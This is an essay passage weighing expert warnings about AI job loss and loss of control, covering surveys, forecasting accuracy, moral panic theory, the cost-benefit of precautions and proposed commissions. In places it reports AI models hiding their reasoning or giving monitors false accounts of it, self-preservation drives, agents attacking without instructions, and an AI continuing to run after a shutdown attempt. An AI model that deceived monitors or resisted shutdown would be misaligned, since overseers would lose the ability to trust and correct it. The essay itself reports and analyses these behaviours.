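| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AI systems will try to preserve themselves, but they differ a lot on whether people could still switch them off. That second step has the least evidence of any in the argument about loss of control.

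The survey is a rough guide to the whole profession. Only about 10 percent of the people Field wrote to replied, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. They may agree partly because they have read and discussed the same things.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. It may, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation is therefore no argument that the worry is warranted, just as it is no argument for astrology that people who know its terms probably believe in it more than the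 average person does.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports more specific answers from a standing panel of forecasters. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, assuming they did, a median year of 2050. Together these imply a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave the same 80 percent and a median year of 2047. Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, is very far from both groups' forecasts.

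Staff at Anthropic, a leading laboratory, are closer to Christiano. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked them and American adults mostly the same questions. Ninety-one percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast of US growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public.

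The staff may know better, since they see new models first. But people who expect enormous progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and some of the staff's work, such as programming, suits AI unusually well. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups broadly agreed about what AI can do today and disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve.

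Koçak and colleagues found something similar in their podcast interviews, where opposing speakers seldom disagreed about present facts. This limits what an insider's testimony can settle, because private knowledge of today's models helps with the questions people disagree about least.

Mills (2026) reports more alarming testimony in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for human monitors.

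These people meet the first condition for useful testimony better than almost anyone, because outsiders cannot see the tests. But two dozen unnamed sources are not a representative sample, and those who speak to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Several may also have been describing the same few experiments. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed early training of one recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company disputed in its reply that there is a problem, which makes the account more credible, though publishing the test results would be much better than either reply.

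Most experts still expect AI to do more good than harm, so the insiders who warn are not typical of their field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters predicted a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a similar gap between optimistic insiders and a wary public.

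### How well they have forecast AI

For several years, most experts and forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters badly underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

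In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that later occurred on four measures of AI progress, and experts gave 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For one of the four, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. The experts may have been closer because specialists are hopeful about their own field, not because they understood AI better. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

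Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Over fifteen years, that is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year. A year later, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

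In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd had a stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that human-level AI was quite likely by 2030.

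AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, gives a less favorable assessment. Only one of its five settled forecasts had come true by September 2026. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Both assessments can be right, because the website counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

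The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrongly expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. He was an authority on image recognition, but the forecast also depended on how hospitals work and what else radiologists do. Being right about what AI can do does not make someone a good judge of its effect on jobs, and it may not make them a good judge of catastrophic risk either. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk.

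*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast of when AI will match people also moved, from 2061 to 2047, in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers may have been responding to real progress, but forecasters have tended to place this milestone 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, so part of the shift could be habit.

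It is reasonable to assume that expert panels predict somewhat slower progress in AI capabilities than will occur, and that laboratory heads predict somewhat faster progress. A group's median forecast is also a better guide than most of its members' forecasts. In the tournament, the median was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat an algorithm that simply extended recent trends.

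### Whether the warnings are advertising

The charge that laboratory heads warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful deserves a serious answer, because a lot of money is at stake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* adds the charge that fear of AI helps established companies keep out competitors. A large laboratory can afford licences and safety checks more easily than a small firm or a group of volunteers.

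The second charge has some support, though a company can believe its own warnings and still prefer rules that suit it. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would have overridden many state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because of the state laws it would have replaced, Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than no new law.

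Advertising is a poor explanation for much of the alarm, though. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave similar warnings decades before companies sold chatbots. Field cites a survey of AI researchers in which about 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, and most people who publish research on AI do not run AI companies. If the warnings were mainly a sales technique, one would also expect insiders to sound calmer in private than in public. The people who spoke to Mills sounded more alarmed in private, and feared that their executives would put profit before safety.

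This does more to clear the staff of suspicion of self-interest than the executives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such limits could cost OpenAI money, but they could also stop rivals from catching up. Some warnings exist because American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if they leave one out.

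A speaker's commercial motive is also not enough to judge whether a warning or a reassurance is true. Such a motive would explain both why IBM's engineer called machines harmless in 1960 and why a laboratory head calls them dangerous now.

### Warnings that deserve a hearing

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines experts whose correct warnings went unheeded. Clarke was a White House official who warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, and Eddy is a former diplomat. One of the experts, Harry Markopolos, told regulators for years that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Another, a Japanese scientist, warned that a tsunami could strike the Fukushima nuclear plant. Clarke and Eddy used such cases to draw up questions about a warning, the person giving it, the critics and the officials who would have to act. The table applies five of the main questions to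 AI.

| Question | Mass unemployment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person a proven expert on the subject? | Often only on the machines, not on the labour market | Often yes; Christiano helped invent a main training method |
| Does the warning rest on data? | Yes for fewer openings for the young, hardly for 10–20% unemployment | Yes for unintended goals, hardly for a takeover |
| Do people dismiss it because it has never happened? | Often | Often |
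| Do critics answer the evidence and not just attack the person? | Many economists do | Some do; others discuss only motives |
| Is it clear who should act? | Mostly, since governments already handle unemployment | No; it could be companies, governments or an international body |

Both warnings deserve consideration under these tests. The Triple Revolution memorandum's claims about machines would have done badly on the first test, because so few of its signers worked with computers. Clarke and Eddy discussed AI and named the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible example of someone whose warning might prove right.

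The tests help identify which warnings to investigate but don't establish whether they are true. Clarke and Eddy derived them mainly from warnings that came true, so they could not tell how often false warnings have the same features. The scientists who feared a swine flu epidemic in 1976 were experts with data, but no epidemic came. If 90 percent of true warnings and 60 percent of false ones passed the tests (both figures are invented), passing would multiply the odds that a warning is true by only 1.5.

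### Moral panic and the origins of a fear

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the theory of moral panic in a 1972 book about how British newspapers reacted to fights at seaside resorts between two groups of teenagers, the mods and the rockers. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a fairly small incident and public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in punishments or controls that may outlast the panic. The people blamed become "folk devils", and the public pays less attention to the deeper causes of its anxiety.

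Some of this fits AI. Protesters have thrown acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised a research institute in Montréal. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that talking about "AI" as a single, independent agent lets companies escape blame. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in, after which people discussed the agents' strange behaviour more than OpenAI's poor security. The complaint about responsibility is fair, but poor security and agents that attack without instructions are both problems, and each makes the other worse.

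The theory fits less well in other ways. Its usual folk devils are people with little power, but here the target is a product made by rich companies. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who refined the theory in the 1990s, added that panics tend to flare up and fade suddenly, whereas American fear of job losses has grown from one year to the next.

Their most important test is disproportion: in a panic, the fear is much greater than the threat. An observer can apply this test to vandalism at a seaside resort by counting the broken windows. With AI, the size of the threat is in dispute, so anyone who calls the fear a panic has already assumed that the threat is much smaller than the fear. Cohen later wrote that calling something a panic does not mean that nothing happened or that the problem is imaginary.

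A psychological account of fear has the same limit. Amy Orben's cycle of technology panics may explain why many people would worry about AI whether or not it was dangerous. If so, their worry is not evidence of either danger or safety. Similarly, a householder who discovers that a smoke detector is sounding because its button is stuck should ignore the noise. A fire is still as likely as it was before the noise began, and the householder can still check for one by feeling whether the kitchen door is hot.

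People who offer reassurance can also be biased. An investor may play down AI's dangers to protect a shareholding, and people who have lived through several false alarms may dismiss the next one out of habit. Neither bias shows that AI is dangerous. Similarly, if every laboratory head's warning proved to be pure salesmanship, an observer should stop counting those warnings as evidence, but the payroll records of young workers and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack would be as strong as before.

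## Deciding what to do before the question is settled

Governments, employers and students have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. They can still choose sensibly, because whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the money and effort it takes as well as the chance of harm. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, argues that policymakers can strengthen support for the unemployed without knowing how many jobs AI will displace or how fast.

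### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution would completely prevent some harm. Without it, the average loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss if it happens. With it, people pay for the precaution whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when it costs less than that average loss. Dividing both sides by the loss gives:

probability of harm > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would avert

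In an invented example, the computers that pay a state's unemployment benefits would break down during mass layoffs, and the late payments would cost families $1 billion in evictions and debt. New computers would prevent this loss for $50 million, so they are worth buying if the chance of mass layoffs is above 5 percent. Paying firms $600 million to keep their staff would also prevent it, but is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent can therefore agree to buy the computers and not pay the firms, without settling their disagreement about the forecast.

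The computers would help in any slump, so the relevant probability is the chance of mass layoffs from any cause. The United States has had three recessions since 2000. In the last one, 24 million people lost their jobs, and states called programmers out of retirement to keep benefits going out, because the systems were written in COBOL, an old computer language that few people still learned. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, uses this story to warn against letting skills die out too early.

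Few precautions work perfectly. If the new computers prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double to 10 percent. But they might also save $30 million by catching fraudulent claims, with or without mass layoffs. The fuller rule is:

probability of harm > (cost − benefits that come anyway) ÷ (loss × share of it prevented)

Here that is $20 million ÷ $500 million, or 4 percent. If the savings exceeded $50 million, the computers would be worth buying even if nobody expected any layoffs.

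### Waiting for better evidence

Decision-makers also have to compare acting now with acting later. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss that has a 30 percent chance of happening. Suppose also that in a year, everyone will know whether the danger is real.

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | $30 million |
| Act now | $10 million |
| Wait a year, then act only if the danger is real | $3 million |
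| The same, but a real danger has an even chance of striking during the year | $16.5 million |

Waiting a year is the best choice if the harm can still be prevented then. Acting now becomes better once a real danger has more than about a one-in-four chance of striking within that year. Waiting is also pointless if it brings no new evidence.

The case for acting early is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, because the loss would include everything people would otherwise have had. This applies more to losing control of AI than to job loss, which usually builds up slowly enough for governments to respond. But some precautions are also hard to reverse, which is a reason to wait before adopting them.

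### How a huge loss can distort the rule

The two invented observers who judged the argument about loss of control put the overall chance of it at 22 percent and 0.6 percent. Suppose losing control would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, and that each of two measures would reduce the risk by a tenth. Outside testing and monitoring for $10 billion would be worth the money if the chance of losing control were above 0.1 percent, so both observers should want it. A long halt to AI development that cost $2 trillion would be worth it only if the chance were above 20 percent, so only the more worried observer should want it, and only by a small margin.

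If the loss were a hundred times larger, the threshold for the halt would fall to 0.2 percent, and the doubtful observer should support it as well. Treating the loss as infinite reduces the threshold to zero, so any chance of harm, however small, justifies any sacrifice. But the same reasoning also justifies racing to develop AI, because AI might help prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and so a halt would also carry a tiny chance of an infinite loss.

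People don't agree on how large a loss extinction would be, but someone who uses the rule honestly can still give it a finite figure and show whether the answer changes when that figure is ten times smaller. They also have to apply the same figure to disasters that the precaution might cause. If a recommendation holds only when the loss is treated as unlimited, it depends on that assumption, and evidence about AI can't change it.

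### What became of the 1966 recommendations

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the forecast that machines would end work, yet it recommended a large programme of help. It wanted the government to keep total spending high and do more for people who would not benefit from a boom. Unemployment fell while the commission was meeting, but its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that this had not changed its basic recommendations.

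The Commission proposed public jobs for the people employers were least likely to hire. It suggested starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 full-time posts, and estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. A 1967 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives to guarantee work to the unemployed did not become law. Congress began paying for public jobs on a large scale in 1971, after a recession, and continued under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment and Training Administration (ETA)*, the programme grew from 310,000 jobs to 600,000 by the end of fiscal year 1977, with funds for 725,000 the next year.

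Some local governments used the money for staff they would have hired anyway, and cases of fraud damaged the programme's reputation. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reported that Congress was ending the public jobs, as the Reagan administration had asked. GAO's *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs* (1982) found that 44.9 percent of former participants were employed afterwards and 5.5 percent had gone into education or training. Those numbers cannot show whether the jobs helped without figures for similar people who never took part.

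The income floor came closer to passing as a whole. Welfare rules at the time cut a family's benefits by a dollar for every dollar it earned, so many poor families gained nothing by working. The Commission asked Congress to study a "negative income tax", under which the Treasury would pay families below a certain income and reduce the payment by less than a dollar for each extra dollar they earned. Proposals at the time would have cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year. In 1969 a later commission drafted such a plan and President Richard Nixon proposed a very similar one, according to a speaker at the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *President's Statement for Principles of Welfare Reform* (1977). The House passed Nixon's plan, but the Senate did not. Congress enacted only parts of the idea: a minimum income in 1972 for poor people who were old, blind or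 disabled, and a tax credit in 1975 for low-paid parents.

Job matching was a more modest success. The members imagined a national computer service, with terminals in workplaces, that would let employers search for staff and job seekers find openings in other regions. The government opened its first computerised job bank in 1968 and put a national one online in 1995. It closed that site in 2007, by which time private websites did much the same thing. Anthropic (2026) proposes better matching in its economic policy framework, but cites careful studies from several countries that found only modest effects on how many people get work.

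Relocation aid stayed small. The Commission wanted a permanent version of an experiment that paid unemployed people to move to a promised job. It warned that money was probably a smaller obstacle than fear of the unknown, and that families might need a visit beforehand, help with housing, and compensation if they had to sell a home at a loss. Congress never offered such aid to displaced workers in general. People who lost jobs to imports could claim moving costs under a trade programme, but that programme stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022.

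All four proposals could have been useful even though the alarm was false, because people needed such help for reasons unrelated to an automation revolution. Miners in isolated valleys had already lost their jobs, and a recession pushed unemployment to 8.5 percent in 1975. Relocation and matching were likely to bring modest benefits at a modest cost. Public jobs were worth their cost only if they employed people who would otherwise have been out of work, and the programme of the 1970s did not always do that.

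A fifth measure, better unemployment insurance, had the strongest case. American benefits replaced about 35 percent of former earnings, while benefits in most of the Western European countries the Commission studied usually replaced more than half. In June 1965 the members unanimously urged Congress to raise benefits and pay them for longer. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* reports that bipartisan commissions since 1980 have repeatedly recommended basic improvements to the same system. The country has still not adopted the measure after sixty years, although it would be worth adopting under almost any forecast.

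### When success makes a warning look false

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Before 2000, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing this fault, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, also still exists. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and destroy the layer. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end it.

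Evidence other than the outcome can help separate a prevented harm from a false alarm:

| Question | Y2K | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm begin before people removed the cause? | Yes, in tests and some early errors; programs failed when engineers set their clocks forward | Yes; in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica |
| What happened where people did little? | Few serious failures | No comparison, because everyone shares one atmosphere |
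| Did the harm continue where the cause remained? | Sometimes; a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for over 150 pregnant women | Yes; the losses continued while CFCs stayed in the air, and are now slowly shrinking |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Nobody knows | In a NASA-led simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065 |

The ozone warning is one of the clearest cases of prevented harm in history, since scientists understood the chemistry, measured the damage and watched it ease. The Y2K fault was also real, and repairs to bank and payroll systems almost certainly prevented many errors, but forecasts of failing power grids and a collapsing economy were probably false alarms. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had prepared little also came through well, though some of them were using software that its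 makers had already repaired, which weakens the comparison.

Governments could make future cases easier to judge by planning a comparison. If some states modernise their unemployment systems before the next recession and others do not, the difference in late payments will show how much the modernisation helped. Without such a plan, people who supported the preparations and people who thought them unnecessary can both cite an uneventful year as proof.

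### When the precaution does the damage

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity. People heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led to more than 1,200 extra deaths in cold weather by 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The deaths from cold count against the rule, but these figures do not prove that the shutdown was wrong, because it may have prevented another accident.

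A mistaken response to AI could do lasting damage to training. Price recalls that when Geoffrey Hinton made his mistaken forecast about radiologists in 2016, he also advised that we stop training them. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years after college, so hospitals that had followed the advice could not have replaced the missing doctors quickly. Price worries that students and employers will abandon essential occupations because of a forecast, leaving the country short of people for work AI has not taken over. Training a small reserve of people would be partly wasted if AI does replace them, but a shortage would do much more harm if it does not.

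False alarms might also lead people to ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share between areas (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states ten years later, the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people said they took shelter.

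Death counts are stronger evidence than people's reports of what they did, though areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous in ways the researchers could not measure. It is also unclear how far either result applies to AI, because one weather service issues tornado warnings several times a year, while alarms about jobs come from different people, often decades apart. It is reasonable to count some loss of trust as a harm of false alarms, but a forecaster can reduce it by giving a probability, since a forecast of "one chance in five" is not proved wrong when nothing happens.

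### The Economy of the Future Commission Act

Congress is considering another commission. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) on 11 March. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House version in April. Supporters of the Senate bill include Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and a group that campaigns for AI safety, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers*, 2026).

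The sponsors describe its purpose differently. Warner said the changes are coming and the question is whether the country is prepared. Jacobs said Congress needs to understand whether young people's fears are well-founded (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026). The bill's text is closer to Warner's view, since it calls for laws to deal with economic changes caused by AI adoption.

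| | Commission of 1964 | Proposed commission |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 14 people from outside government, whom the president chose | 10 people whom party leaders in Congress choose, including 4 legislators |
| Conflicts of interest | Thomas Watson of IBM stood aside on computers | Nobody with a personal or financial interest in the work may join |
| Final report | About 18 months after the law | 13 months after the law, with an interim report at 7 |
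| Period covered | 10 years | Estimates for 5 and 10 years ahead |
| Main questions | The pace and effects of technical change, unmet public needs, and remedies | Jobs, tax revenue, education, retraining, unemployment insurance and competitiveness |

The interim report would estimate how AI will change employment in each of about a thousand industries, and the commission would have to state its confidence. This improves on the projections for 1975, which gave no probability and assumed an unemployment rate that never occurred. But the effects of AI seem to appear in particular occupations and age groups, and if an accounting firm hired fewer graduates and more senior staff, the industry total would not change. The bill also doesn't require the commission to assess how fast AI is improving, which is the question the 1966 report began with.

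The rule on conflicts of interest would prevent a repeat of Watson's awkward position. It would probably exclude people who have seen unreleased models, though the commission could order them to testify. The outside experts must know about AI, education, retraining or taxation, but labour economics is not on the list. The bill would exempt the commission's records from freedom of information law, which would make its estimates harder for outsiders to check.

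In June 2026 the Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. The House bill had gone to five committees. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the next Congress meets in January 2027.

Private groups have started similar work. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to prepare for several possible futures. In December a task force organised by a think tank and NVIDIA, which sells chips that run AI, made 19 recommendations to be carried out within one to two years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*.

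### Fixing thresholds in advance

The bill does not specify what the government should do if unemployment reaches a particular level. Without such a threshold, people will argue again over whether the evidence is strong enough each time new figures come out. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that uncertainty has led to complaints that it is too early to do much, or even to discuss what to do in a given scenario. The economists who signed the July 2026 statement replied that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", as quoted in Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026).

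Anthropic ties its proposals to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 percent, the government would improve job matching, offer insurance against lower pay and give more people investment accounts. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment rose above any previous peak, the government might need new taxes and lasting income support. In 1966, Bowen had ruled out deliberately slowing technology. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that also held back its rivals, but anyone can use thresholds with different numbers or remedies.

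The United States already has one such mechanism. Since 1970 a federal programme has lengthened unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions. Those extensions worked reasonably well in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, so an automatic threshold is mainly useful in case a future Congress cannot agree on an extension.

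Unemployment is a suitable trigger for income support, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause. But it is a poor trigger for limits on AI, because an ordinary recession would set off the limits, and pay or junior hiring could fall for a long time without triggering them. Anthropic therefore suggests also watching wages, underemployment and the share of adults in the labour force.

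A threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to prepare. If AI's effect on unemployment doubled every year and a new benefits system took two years to build, a state that needed the system when the effect reached 4 percentage points would have to start building at 1 point, when the effect is still hard to detect. Slow work such as replacing computers therefore should not wait for a trigger, though changes to payments can wait if a working system can make them in a week. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* similarly questions whether the training schemes in six recent bills could grow quickly enough if job losses came fast.

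For loss of control, the trigger would have to be an event, such as an AI system continuing to operate after its developers try to stop it. A government would need to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown and which computers the order covers, because there might be no time afterwards.
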